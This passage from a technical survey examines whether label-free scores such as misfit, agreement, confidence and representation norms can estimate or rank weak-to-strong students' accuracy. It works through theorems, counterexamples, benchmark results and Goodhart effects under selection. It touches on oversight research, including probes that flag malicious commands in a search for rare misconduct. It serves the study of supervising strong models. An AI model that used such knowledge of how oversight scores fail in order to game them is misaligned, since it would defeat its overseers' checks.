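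The same thing happened with features that the researchers had not added. For a collection of statements by politicians and others, the question in the prompt was whether each statement was factually correct. All the methods except a group that combined many simple probes gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its correctness.

The methods also gave confident scores where no correct answer existed. The team mixed maths solutions with political opinions and checked whether the methods scored the opinions near the middle of the scale. For every method, less than 60% of the variation in scores came from the maths solutions, so the scores for opinions were almost as extreme as those for the maths solutions.

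In the last kind of test, which resembles a search for rare misconduct, the methods had to rank malicious computer commands as more suspicious than safe ones after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. Most ranked a malicious command above a safe one at most 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe trained on labeled answers to a much easier question, which of two numbers is larger, did so 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

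## Predicting the student's gain from its differences with the supervisor

Agreement methods count agreement between models as evidence of accuracy. Misfit methods instead treat the student's differences from its supervisor as a measure of how much it has improved. Burns and colleagues had seen larger gains where students disagreed more with their supervisors, and later work formalized this observation as a theorem.

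The theorem concerns models that predict numbers. A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the correct answers, and the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Measuring the misfit requires no ground truth. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under three conditions

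student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.12, the student's error is at most 0.18. Without the conditions, the student's error could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.80.

### Why the misfit becomes a gain

The student in the theorem has a fixed representation, which turns each input into a list of numbers, and training adjusts only a final layer on top of it. The functions that this final layer can produce are the student's class. The conditions are:

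- The student has the smallest misfit that any function in its class can reach.
- The class is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. Linear final layers satisfy this.
- The class contains a function that gives the correct answer to every input.

The supervisor can be any function at all.

Write y for the correct answer, w for the supervisor's prediction, s for the student's and E for the average over inputs. Expanding the square gives

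E[(w − y)²] = E[(s − y)²] + E[(w − s)²] + 2·E[(w − s)(s − y)]

The left-hand side is the supervisor's error. The first two terms on the right are the student's error and the misfit, so the theorem holds if the last term is not negative.

To see why it can't be negative, imagine moving the student's predictions a small fraction t of the way towards the correct answers. The new predictions still belong to the student's class, because the class is convex and contains both s and y. Their misfit is

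E[(w − s)²] + 2t·E[(w − s)(s − y)] + t²·E[(s − y)²]

The middle term cannot be negative. If it were, a very small t would make the new misfit smaller than the old one, because the t² term would hardly matter. But the student already has the smallest misfit in its class.

If the class contains every linear function of the representation, the predictions can also move away from the correct answers without leaving the class. The last term is then zero, and the gain equals the misfit.

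### Large misfits without a gain

A badly trained student can also differ greatly from its supervisor. Suppose training stops early, when the misfit is 0.25 and still falling. The inequality would then give an error of at most 0.05, but the student's error could be anywhere from almost 0 to 1.10. The first condition excludes this student, because further training would reduce its misfit. It also excludes most of the methods that researchers might want to compare, since only one set of predictions in a class has the smallest misfit. For example, a loss term that pulls the student away from the weak labels violates the condition.

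Researchers can check the first two conditions without ground truth, but not the third, which determines whether a difference from the supervisor is an improvement. Charikar and colleagues illustrated this by swapping the two models, so that the one with the better representation supervised the other. The misfit then matched the student's loss in accuracy instead of its gain.

The larger model is not always the better one. In one simulation, an 8-layer student learned from a 2-layer supervisor. When both had built their representations from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each, the student improved on its supervisor by about the misfit. With only 5 tasks of 250 examples each, the supervisor had the better representation, and the misfit again measured the student's loss rather than its gain.

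For yes-or-no answers scored as 1 or 0, the squared error is the error rate and the misfit is the rate of disagreement. A gain as large as the misfit would mean the student is right every time the two models disagree. With a 70%-accurate supervisor and 75% agreement, as in the opening example, the student would then be 95% accurate, the highest accuracy possible. The theorem does not cover yes-or-no answers, because averaging a 0 and a 1 gives ½, which is neither answer.

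Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for students that can only approximate the correct answers and that learn from a limited number of weak labels. It adds error terms to the bound. One term grows with √ε, where ε is the error of the best function in the class, so even an ε of 0.01 could add on the order of 0.1, nearly as much as the misfit in the first example. The terms for limited data shrink with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels.

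### Choosing a supervisor for a molecular model

In simulations with 100 tasks, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. Charikar and colleagues then used three datasets of physical properties of molecules, such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a 12-layer model pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were much smaller models with two layers and little pretraining. The gain again followed the misfit closely.

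They also used the inequality to choose the supervisor with the smallest difference between its own error and the misfit. The table shows the results for one property, lipophilicity, averaged over three splits of the data.

| Supervisor's hidden dimension | Supervisor error − misfit | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.90 | 1.07 |
| 48 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| 24 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| 64 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
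| 32 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.15 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 1.15 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.24 |

The rule picked the best supervisor and put 25 of the 28 pairs in the right order. The students in the three misordered pairs differed by less than 0.015, which is within the variation between splits. The rule was less good at estimating the error itself. Every student did 0.04 to 0.17 worse than the simple inequality allows, and the shortfall was largest for the best supervisors.

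However, this estimator requires labels, because the middle column includes the supervisor's true error. Without labels, one can calculate only the misfit, and a large misfit could come from a good student or a poor supervisor.

### Extending the inequality to classification

Most of the weak-to-strong experiments ask models to choose between answers, and train them with cross-entropy instead of squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, proved that the geometric argument also works for a wide family of losses called Bregman divergences. For cross-entropy, the misfit becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student's probabilities to the supervisor's:

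misfit = E[s·ln(s/w) + (1 − s)·ln((1 − s)/(1 − w))]

Here s and w are the probabilities that the student and supervisor give to "yes". If the supervisor gives 60% and the student 90%, the misfit is 0.23 whichever answer is right. But the student's cross-entropy is 0.41 lower than the supervisor's if the right answer is "yes", and 1.39 higher if it is "no". The theorem can still guarantee an average gain because it assumes that the student's class contains the true probabilities.

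The theorem does not apply to an ordinary student, because ordinary training minimizes the divergence with the two models in the opposite order from this formula. In the same example, that divergence is 0.31. Convexity is also a problem, because the average of two logistic classifiers is generally not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k classifiers on top of the student's representation and minimize the divergence in the formula's order. This leaves an error term that vanishes as k grows. With about 100 classifiers, the gain followed the misfit well on language and image datasets. However, the gain is a reduction in cross-entropy, which a student can achieve without getting more answers right.

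*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* does without both the convex class and the assumption that it contains the correct answers. It considers averages over many repetitions of the whole procedure, in which supervisor and student vary with their training data and other random choices. For squared loss, its result amounts to

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit + 2·r·d

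where r is the square root of the student's error. To find d, take all the supervisors that could have produced a given student and average their predictions. The typical distance between the student's predictions and this average is d.

If d is zero, the bound reduces to the original inequality, but it is sensitive to d. With a supervisor error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.12, a d of only 0.1 raises the student's maximum error from 0.18 to 0.29, which removes almost all of the guaranteed gain. In practice, d usually cannot be calculated, although averaging several supervisors might approximate the target. The paper gives a favourable case, a form of linear regression in which d shrinks to zero as the student gets larger while the misfit stays above zero.

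A student with a d of zero can still repeat its supervisor's systematic mistakes. If every possible supervisor makes the same mistake, their average contains it too, and a student that repeats it matches the average. The inequality still holds, but the copied mistake adds nothing to the misfit or the gain.

### Predicting the student's error before training it

Misfit can be measured only after the student has been trained. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) instead uses the two models' representations of unlabeled inputs to predict which supervisors will produce good students.

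Any set of answers to n inputs is a list of n numbers. The matrix P_w takes such a list and returns roughly the part that the supervisor can reproduce from its representation, and P_s does the same for the student. The identity matrix I leaves a list unchanged, so I − P_w returns the part that the supervisor can't reproduce.

A supervisor trained on the correct answers y predicts about P_w·y. A student trained on those predictions gives P_s·P_w·y, whereas the same model trained on ground truth would give P_s·y. The difference between them is

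P_s(I − P_w)·y

This is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can learn. Errors that the student's representation can't express do not affect its answers to new inputs. Xue and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions on the representations, the average squared size of this difference closely matches the gap between the student's predictions and those of the strong-ceiling model.

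One of their examples shows how a student can outperform its supervisor even when it fits every weak label. The supervisor works from a noisy version of the correct answer, in which the answer accounts for 60% of the variation, and the supervisor's error is 0.40. The student's representation contains the answer without noise, along with thousands of random features that let it memorise its training labels. The memorised noise has almost no effect on new inputs, and the student's error is 0.16.

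In this example, the gain of 0.24 equals the misfit on new inputs. On the training inputs, where the student matches its supervisor almost perfectly, the misfit is close to zero. Anyone who uses misfit to predict a gain therefore has to measure it on inputs the student did not train on.

The expression P_s(I − P_w)·y still contains the correct answers, y. To avoid needing them, Xue and colleagues use the matrix's operator norm, ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of numbers. A norm of 0 means the supervisor's errors contain nothing the student could learn, while a norm near 1 means the student could fully learn some pattern that its supervisor misses.

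The norm describes the worst case over all possible sets of correct answers, so its value is the same for every task that uses the same inputs and representations. It can also be far from the actual error. In the noisy example, its square is 0.40, while the student's error is 0.16. The norm is therefore better for ranking supervisors than for estimating accuracy, and Xue and colleagues used it for ranking in three experiments.

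| Student | Supervisors | Tasks | Part of the student trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Three molecular properties | Final layer |
| NV-Embed-v2, which turns text into lists of numbers | 22 other models of the same kind | Two sets of moral judgments | Final layer |
| Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Science questions, product reviews and reading questions | Whole model |

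They compared the norm with the students' true errors using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation was high in all three experiments, including the last, where training changes the representations and the theory no longer strictly applies.

The norm was also a better predictor than model size. Some of the smaller molecular supervisors produced better students than larger ones did, probably because the smaller ones had more pretraining, and the norm reflected this. Among the smaller language models, the norm still predicted the student's error well, even though the size of the internal representation did not.

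### Tuning the metric with labels

P_w and P_s each have two hyperparameters. One sets the minimum size for a component of the representation to be kept. The other, β, represents everything in training that discourages a model from fitting weak patterns. A component of strength λ keeps a fraction λ/(λ + β) of its size, so when β is 0.1, a component of strength 0.9 keeps 90% and one of strength 0.01 keeps about 9%.

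In the molecular experiment, Xue and colleagues set all four values to 0.1. In the second experiment, they used a different set of values for both datasets. For Qwen-7B, they tried up to 98 combinations on each dataset and reported the best result. They present the metric as a way to estimate performance without labeled data. Calculating the metric requires no labels, but tuning it this way does require them, because finding the combination with the highest correlation requires the students' true errors.

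The tuning explains only part of the result. Even the worst combination had a correlation of about 0.6 on the Qwen-7B datasets, which typically means that about 70% of pairs are in the right order. A researcher without labels could expect a correlation between about 0.6 and the best reported figure.

All three experiments varied the supervisor but kept the student and its training method fixed, so P_s was the same throughout and the norm mainly measured how much of what the student can represent can also be represented by the supervisor. Two losses applied to the same pair of models would get the same score unless someone adjusted β for each, and there is no rule for doing that without labels. The apparent conflict with Goel and colleagues, who found larger gains when student and supervisor were less similar, arises because they measured improvement, whereas the norm predicts the student's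 final error. That error can be low after a small gain if the supervisor was good to begin with.

A further difficulty is that nobody can read out a human supervisor's internal representation as a list of numbers. The theory also assumes that the supervisor learned from correct answers and makes mistakes only because of limits in its representation, but people can be wrong because they learned the wrong answer.

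### Two worlds with the same misfit

Charikar and colleagues' third condition is that the student's class contains the correct answers. Without it, the same training can help in one world and harm in another, as an example by Li and Cai shows.

Each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each worth +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. The first supervisor predicts 2u + z + v, so its student learns 2u + z. The second supervisor predicts −2u + z − v, so its student learns −2u + z. Both students have a misfit of 1, the smallest they can reach. The correct answer is ½u + v in one world and −½u − v in the other.

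| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Error of supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from supervisor 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain from supervisor 2 | 3 | −1 |

The first supervisor in the first world has error 1.5u + z, whose mean square is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25. Its student drops v, which the supervisor had right in this world, and this raises the student's error to 4.25. The misfit inequality would predict a gain of at least 1 in every case, but it is wrong in half of them.

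The table also shows that finding the student that gains the most accuracy is a different goal from finding the most accurate student. In the first world, the second supervisor's student gains 3 and the first supervisor's student loses 1, but the first supervisor's student is still more accurate.

Comparing the supervisors' predictions does not show which world is real, because it can't detect the error they share. The predictions differ by 4u + 2v in both worlds, and their average error is z minus the correct answer, which is unknown.

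### How many correct labels close the gap

The missing information is a single average. For any supervisor and student,

gain = E[w²] − E[s²] − 2·E[y·(w − s)]

Unlabeled data are enough to calculate the first two terms. Only the last term contains the correct answer, multiplied by the part of the supervisor's prediction that the student did not adopt. In the example, the first two terms add up to 1, and the last is −2 in the first world and +2 in the second, so the gains are −1 and 3.

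A few correct labels can therefore go a long way. Here, y·(w − s) is 0.5 or 1.5 for any input in the first world and −0.5 or −1.5 in the second, so one label without noise would tell the two worlds apart. Real problems are harder because there are more than two possibilities, and labels can be noisy. Li and Cai show that the number of labels needed to decide whether training helped is proportional to

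(σ²/γ²)·log(1/δ)

where σ² is the noise in the labels, γ is how far the gain is from zero and δ is the acceptable chance of a wrong decision. Halving the gain quadruples the number of labels.

Judging many supervisors at once can take more labels, depending on the similarity of the parts that the student drops. In simulations that required every decision to be right 90% of the time, 100 to 110 labels were enough for 2 to 256 supervisors when those parts were identical. When they were unrelated, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

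Labels can also help decide how much weight to give each supervisor. With m supervisors and n labels, the expected extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most (m − 1)·v²/n, where v² is a limit on the average squared label for any input. In the two-world example, the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8, but which supervisor should get 5/8 depends on the world. Without labels, one can do no better than equal weights, which give an extra error of 0.25. With 100 noise-free labels, the expected extra error is at most about 0.02.

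If there are at least three supervisors and their errors are unrelated in a suitable sense, choosing the weights requires only one more unknown number, however many supervisors there are. This assumption resembles the one behind Dawid and Skene's method, except that each supervisor's errors must be unrelated to what the student learns from the others. It fails if students absorb the same mistakes from different supervisors. Even when it holds, we can't tell from it whether training helped.

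These results assume squared loss and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model. Li and Cai tested the results only in simulations. The labeled inputs also have to be a random sample of the task, and even then, a mistake that affects 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 labels. If people can check only the easy inputs, the sample is not random, and it would leave out the inputs on which a weak supervisor is most likely to be wrong.

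## Whether the estimates put weak-to-strong training methods in the right order

How well an estimator ranks training methods depends less on the size of its bias than on how much the bias varies between configurations.

### Measuring a ranking

Kendall's tau compares every pair of configurations. If an estimator puts a share A of the pairs in the right order and there are no ties, then

tau = 2A − 1

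Spearman's rank correlation instead uses the difference d between each configuration's place in the estimated order and its place in the true one. For n configurations without ties,

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Both measures are 1 when the order is correct, −1 when it is reversed, and 0 on average when it is random. Selection regret is the accuracy lost by choosing the configuration with the highest estimated accuracy instead of the most accurate one.

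The table shows four sets of estimates for configurations whose true accuracies are 78%, 80%, 83% and 85%.

| Estimates (%) | Average error (points) | Kendall's tau | Spearman correlation | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85, 87, 90, 92 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 84, 82, 81, 79 | 4 | −1 | −1 | 7 |
| 80, 78, 83, 85 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 78, 80, 85, 83 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 2 |

The estimates in the top row are all seven points too high, but they rank the configurations correctly. Those in the second row are closer to the truth but rank the configurations in exactly the reverse order, so picking the highest estimate selects the worst configuration. Choosing at random would lose only 3.5 points on average.

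The last two rows are equally good by every measure except regret. A rank correlation falls as much for a mix-up among the worst configurations as for one among the best, while regret depends only on which configuration is ranked first. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) therefore uses a Spearman correlation that gives more weight to models near the top of either ranking. In one example, models with accuracies from 40% to 70% had nearly the same score, yet the ordinary correlation was about 0.85, compared with about 0.25 for the weighted version.

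A high correlation also does not guarantee a good choice between candidates. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates how large the loss can be at a given correlation when an evaluator picks one of several candidates on each task. With 15 or more candidates, even a Pearson correlation of 0.9 does not rule out the largest possible loss. This is a worst case, and losses were far smaller in simulations with random errors.

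Viola also shows that a researcher can have estimates that rank the methods correctly on every dataset and still choose the method with the worst average accuracy. Suppose method A is 90% accurate on one dataset and 70% on another, while method B is 80% and 76% accurate. A has the higher average, 80% against 78%. Estimates of 90% and 60% for A, and 88% and 76% for B, rank the methods correctly on both datasets, but they average 75% for A and 82% for B. A researcher who compared the average estimates would therefore choose B.

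### How training choices change the bias

Agreement with the supervisor shows how a change of training method can change an estimator's bias. Let e1 be the supervisor's error rate on a two-class task, c the share of its errors that the student repeats, and n the share of all inputs on which the student makes a new mistake. Then

student accuracy = 1 − c·e1 − n

agreement = 1 − (1 − c)·e1 − n

Agreement with the supervisor ranks methods correctly when they differ only in how many new mistakes the student makes, because reducing new mistakes raises accuracy and agreement equally. When methods differ only in c, the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student copies, agreement ranks them in reverse, because less copying raises accuracy and lowers agreement by the same amount. With a 70%-accurate supervisor, for example, cutting c from 60% to 40% raises accuracy by six points and lowers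 agreement by six.

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues makes large students copy their weak supervisor less, so it is likely to rank too low by agreement. It also raises the students' confidence, so it is likely to rank too high by average confidence.

The number of epochs matters too. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a simplified setting, that a student can fit every correct weak label early in training while rejecting every wrong one. In the paper's experiments, accuracy often fell later in training to the supervisor's level or below. If the weak labels are 70% accurate, an early student that goes on to fit all of them raises its agreement with the labels from 70% to 100%, while its accuracy on the training inputs falls from 100% to 70%. Disagreement between seeds could also fall along with accuracy if all the runs learn the same wrong labels.

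Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, so agreement tends to favour smaller students. The supervisor's accuracy also matters, because agreement exceeds the student's accuracy by (2c − 1)·e1, where c is the share of the supervisor's mistakes that the student repeats and e1 is the supervisor's error rate. If c is 0.7, agreement overstates the student's accuracy by 12 points with a 70%-accurate supervisor and by 4 points with a 90%-accurate one.

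### The methods in EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI's replication illustrates what an estimator would have to rank. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B and the student was Llama 3 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters. The team used 25 language datasets and excluded four on which every model was almost perfect. They scored models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

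| Change to training | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the confidence loss | Better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets |
| Penalise uncertain predictions without rounding them | Not convincingly better |
| Train only on inputs where the student is unsure | Not convincingly better |
| Relabel the data with the student's predictions and train a new copy | No consistent improvement |
| Relabel the data with a simple classifier fitted to the student's activations | Poor on many datasets, occasionally better |
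| Drop the weak labels that such a classifier disputes most | Poor on many datasets, occasionally better |

Even the confidence loss did not significantly improve the average score (p = 0.135). It won on 16 datasets, though, and if the two losses were equally good, 16 or more wins would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Its defeats were therefore probably large compared with its wins. If so, an estimator could predict the winner on most datasets and still be wrong about which loss has the better average.

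The team also used a label-free estimator within each run. They trained the student for three epochs and kept the version that best matched the weak labels on held-out inputs. Burns and colleagues used a similar rule. Both rules may discard the best version of the student when a method works by letting the student disagree with its supervisor.

Small differences between methods are hard to measure even with ground truth. Suppose two methods differ by one percentage point in accuracy, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of the test items. With N items, the standard error of the measured difference is about √(d/N). For the difference to be twice its standard error, the test set needs

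N ≈ 4d / 0.01²

| Items on which exactly one method is right | Test items needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 1,600 |
| 10% | 4,000 |
| 20% | 8,000 |

With 1,000 items and d at 10%, the better method should win on 55 items and lose on 45. By chance, it would fail to come out ahead about one time in six. An estimator that always gave the true order would therefore appear to have a tau of only about 0.7 over many such pairs. Variation between training runs, which these figures leave out, makes the comparison harder still. If all the methods are within a point of each other, though, choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy by at most a point.

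### Rankings of image classifiers

Researchers have tested rankings on far more models in image classification. Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking*, collected 573 models and measured how well several scores ranked them on new data. The table gives some of the Spearman correlations between these scores and the models' true performance.

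| New data | Accuracy on familiar data | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence | SoftmaxCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six variants of ImageNet (average) | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Noisy CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | −0.02 | −0.11 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Thresholded confidence was excellent on the ImageNet variants but poor on the other two datasets. SoftmaxCorr, the team's own method, was more stable. It gives a high score to a model whose predictions are confident and spread over the classes in the right proportions. A student that confidently repeated its supervisor's mistakes could still get a perfect score if its answers had those proportions.

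SoftmaxCorr also ranked versions of the same network saved during training, with correlations above 0.93 for four networks on one dataset. This is encouraging for deciding when to stop training, but these networks learned from correct labels, so they couldn't lose accuracy by fitting a supervisor's mistakes. Tu and colleagues also ranked models by how often they disagreed with one strong reference model. The correlation ranged from −0.38 to 0.75 across six datasets, so comparing students with a single reference model may not be enough to rank them.

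Some scores use only a model's internal representation of the inputs. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tested several of these on 260 vision models and six datasets. It measured accuracy by fitting a linear classifier to each representation. The most reliable score was intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of values needed to describe where an input lies in the representation. Models with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate, with correlations between −0.18 and −0.76. But among ResNets, one of the four architectures, the relationship was not statistically significant on four of the six datasets.

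Another score, RankMe, measures how many directions a representation uses. On CIFAR-100, its correlation with accuracy was only 0.24 across all the models, but between 0.60 and 0.90 within each architecture. RankMe was useful for comparing models with the same architecture, but differences between architectures hid the relationship in a ranking of all the models.

The training objective also mattered. Self-Cluster, which measures how tightly representations bunch together, had correlations between −0.63 and −0.91 on five of the six datasets for models trained without labels. It had no significant correlation on any dataset for models trained with labels. On satellite images, the NE-Sum score had a correlation of 0.37 for models trained without labels and −0.28 for models trained with them. Changing the loss in weak-to-strong training is a smaller change than adding or removing labels, but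 it could still change what a score means. If training changes only the final layer, every student has the same representation and so gets the same score.

### Choosing between adaptation methods

Unsupervised domain adaptation is a closer parallel to choosing a weak-to-strong method. It trains a model on labeled data from one source and unlabeled data from another, such as scans from two hospitals. Researchers have to choose an algorithm, its settings and a stopping point without labels for the second source.

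Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026), in *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, trained over 80,000 medical-image models with ten algorithms and ranked them with 13 label-free scores. On one set of brain scans, a score based on a model's loss on the first source had a correlation with accuracy of 0.57 among models from a single algorithm, but −0.04 across algorithms. Part of this drop may come from the narrower range of models in the second comparison, which included only the ten highest-scoring models from each algorithm. On eye scans, another score had a correlation of 0.88 among models from one algorithm and −0.42 among models from another, so it tended to rank the second algorithm's models in reverse order.

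Even when Xiong and colleagues used ground truth to find the best score for each of 11 tasks, the model ranked first by that score was 6.4 points less accurate on average than the best model available. They also found a real case in which the score that ranked models better overall put a less accurate model first. The top model was 81.0% accurate under a score with a correlation of 0.24, and 83.2% accurate under a score with a correlation of 0.16.

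Musgrave and colleagues found similar losses in accuracy when selecting without labels from a million saved models trained with ten algorithms. With the most reliable score for each algorithm, the selected models were on average 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than those selected with true labels. Some were worse than the model before adaptation. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021) reports that on most tasks, selecting without labels lost more accuracy than the best methods had gained over the baselines. We can learn little from a ranking of training methods if selection loses more accuracy than the methods gain.

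The losses can be much larger when the candidates differ greatly. *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,977 programs for training image classifiers from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Using a label-free score to choose among human-designed programs lost about 3 points of accuracy on pictures of textures, but up to 43 points on retinal photographs. Using half of the labels to choose between programs written by AI agents, instead of using them all for training, raised accuracy by 19 to 26 points on the retinal photographs but lowered it on four of the other five datasets. Labels for selection were valuable only where the label-free score had failed, and those cases are hard to identify without labels.

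### An experiment on weak-to-strong students

No published study seems to compare several label-free estimators across a range of weak-to-strong configurations. Existing results are narrower. Xue and colleagues' norm ranked supervisors well, but only for one student and one training method. Seed disagreement had a tau of only about 0.6 within some groups of image classifiers. Consistency tracked accuracy among forecasters, but these were mostly different base models.

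Charikar and colleagues also applied their rule for choosing a supervisor to solubility data. The rule subtracts the misfit from the supervisor's error, so it needs the supervisors' true errors. It ordered 21 of 28 pairs correctly, a tau of 0.5, and picked the best of eight supervisors, so its regret was zero. But its estimate for that supervisor was very poor, since it was −0.89 and a squared error cannot be negative.

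Even knowing the true error rates may not be enough to rank the methods correctly. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open how often the correlation weakens like this with real models.

A direct test could extend EleutherAI's experiment. Four supervisors, three student sizes and four losses make 48 combinations for each dataset. Saving the students at five points in training gives 240 configurations. Training each combination with three seeds would show how much students disagree across seeds. The weak labels should include both systematic and random mistakes at the same overall accuracy, because the two kinds affect copying differently.

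The estimators need different information, so the comparison should separate those that work without any labels from those that need some.

| Estimator | What it needs besides the student and unlabeled inputs |
|---|---|
| Agreement or misfit | The supervisor's predictions |
| Seed disagreement | Further runs of the same configuration |
| Average confidence | Nothing |
| Contradiction rate | Logically related versions of each question |
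| Three-model formula, corrected for shared errors | An independent outside model and the supervisor's accuracy |
| Thresholded confidence | Correct labels for easier tasks |
| Line fitting | Several models and correct labels for easier tasks |

The researchers should fix every estimator's settings in advance. A separate team would hold the ground truth and release it only after receiving the rankings. Each dataset should have several thousand test items, for the reason given above. The researchers could use half of these items to choose the best configuration and the other half to measure its accuracy, because the highest of 240 noisy measurements is likely to be too high.

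The main results would be each estimator's average error, tau and regret, calculated across all 240 configurations and within groups whose configurations differ only in loss, training time, student size or supervisor. Without these groups, an estimator could get a high tau just by giving larger students higher scores, even if it could not distinguish between losses. The team should also compare each estimator's regret with the regret from choosing at random, always using the same default method, and choosing with 25 or 100 correct labels. Margins of error should be based on variation between datasets, because configurations on the same dataset share inputs and models.

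The hardest test of an estimator would be using it to choose a loss when the supervisor's mistakes are systematic. It would be useful there only if it led to better choices than always using the same loss.

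## What selecting and training on label-free scores does to them

A label-free score can track accuracy well across a group of models but stop doing so once researchers pick the highest scorer or train a model to score higher. This is a Goodhart effect. Selection favours existing models with errors that inflate their scores. Training can create such errors where none of those models had them, so it can move the score much further from the model's actual accuracy.

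### The winner's overestimate

Suppose a researcher estimates the accuracy of 100 students. The true accuracies and the estimation errors are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²), or 2.83 points.

The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the student with the highest estimate appears to be about 7.1 points better than the average student. Only half of the variance in the estimates comes from true accuracy, so this student is actually about 3.5 points better than average. Its estimate is therefore about 3.5 points too high, although the 100 estimates are right on average.

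In general, let s be the standard deviation of true accuracy, e that of the errors, and k the expected maximum of the given number of standard normal draws. Then

true lead = k·s² / √(s² + e²)

overestimate = k·e² / √(s² + e²)

Statisticians call this overestimate the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026) measured it in small Qwen language models in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. The models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a set of labeled questions. The labels were correct, so the overestimate came from selecting on a limited set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on held-out questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256.

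Someone who knows s and e can correct for the winner's curse by shrinking the winner's lead, here by half. When Hu and Tang shrank the measured advantage of each round's best rewrite this way, the average overestimate with 16 questions fell from 5.0 to 0.6 points. They could estimate the noise from the models' results on individual labeled questions. But the spread of label-free estimates alone doesn't show how much of that spread comes from differences in true accuracy.

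### A score that rewards imitation

Selecting the highest-scoring student from a longer list of candidates still gives a better student on average if the score's errors are random, but if the score rewards imitation of the supervisor, the selected student will tend to be one that imitates the supervisor more closely.

When a student copies fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, its accuracy rises and its agreement with the supervisor falls by the same amount, while making fewer new mistakes raises both. If differences in copying change students' accuracy with a standard deviation of 3 points, and differences in new mistakes change it independently with a standard deviation of 2 points, then agreement has a variance of 3² + 2² = 13 and a covariance with accuracy of 2² − 3² = −5. Each extra point of agreement therefore goes with an average loss of 5/13 of a point of accuracy.

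The table compares the two kinds of score, with each lead in percentage points above the average student.

| Students compared | Apparent lead, random errors | True lead, random errors | Apparent lead, agreement | True lead, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 5.5 | −2.1 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 9.0 | −3.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 11.7 | −4.5 |

More unlabeled data would reduce sampling error, but it would not help with agreement, because this example already assumes agreement is measured perfectly. If new mistakes varied more than copying did, selecting for agreement would improve accuracy, but a researcher can't tell which varies more without labels.

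### Rare but extreme errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that strict selection on a score can bring no benefit when very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. The paper treats a score as true value plus an independent error and accepts only candidates above a threshold. If the error has light tails, roughly like those of a normal distribution, and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold raises the average true value of the accepted candidates without limit. If the error has much heavier tails than true value, the average eventually falls back to that of all candidates, because an extreme score is then almost always due to an extreme error.

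Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but a similar problem can arise when selecting from a finite list of students. Suppose one student in 100, regardless of accuracy, gets an estimate 20 points too high. A list of 10 has a 10% chance of containing at least one of these students, and a list of 100 has a 63% chance. If there is exactly one, it will almost certainly have the highest estimate and be selected, but on average it will be no more accurate than a student picked at random.

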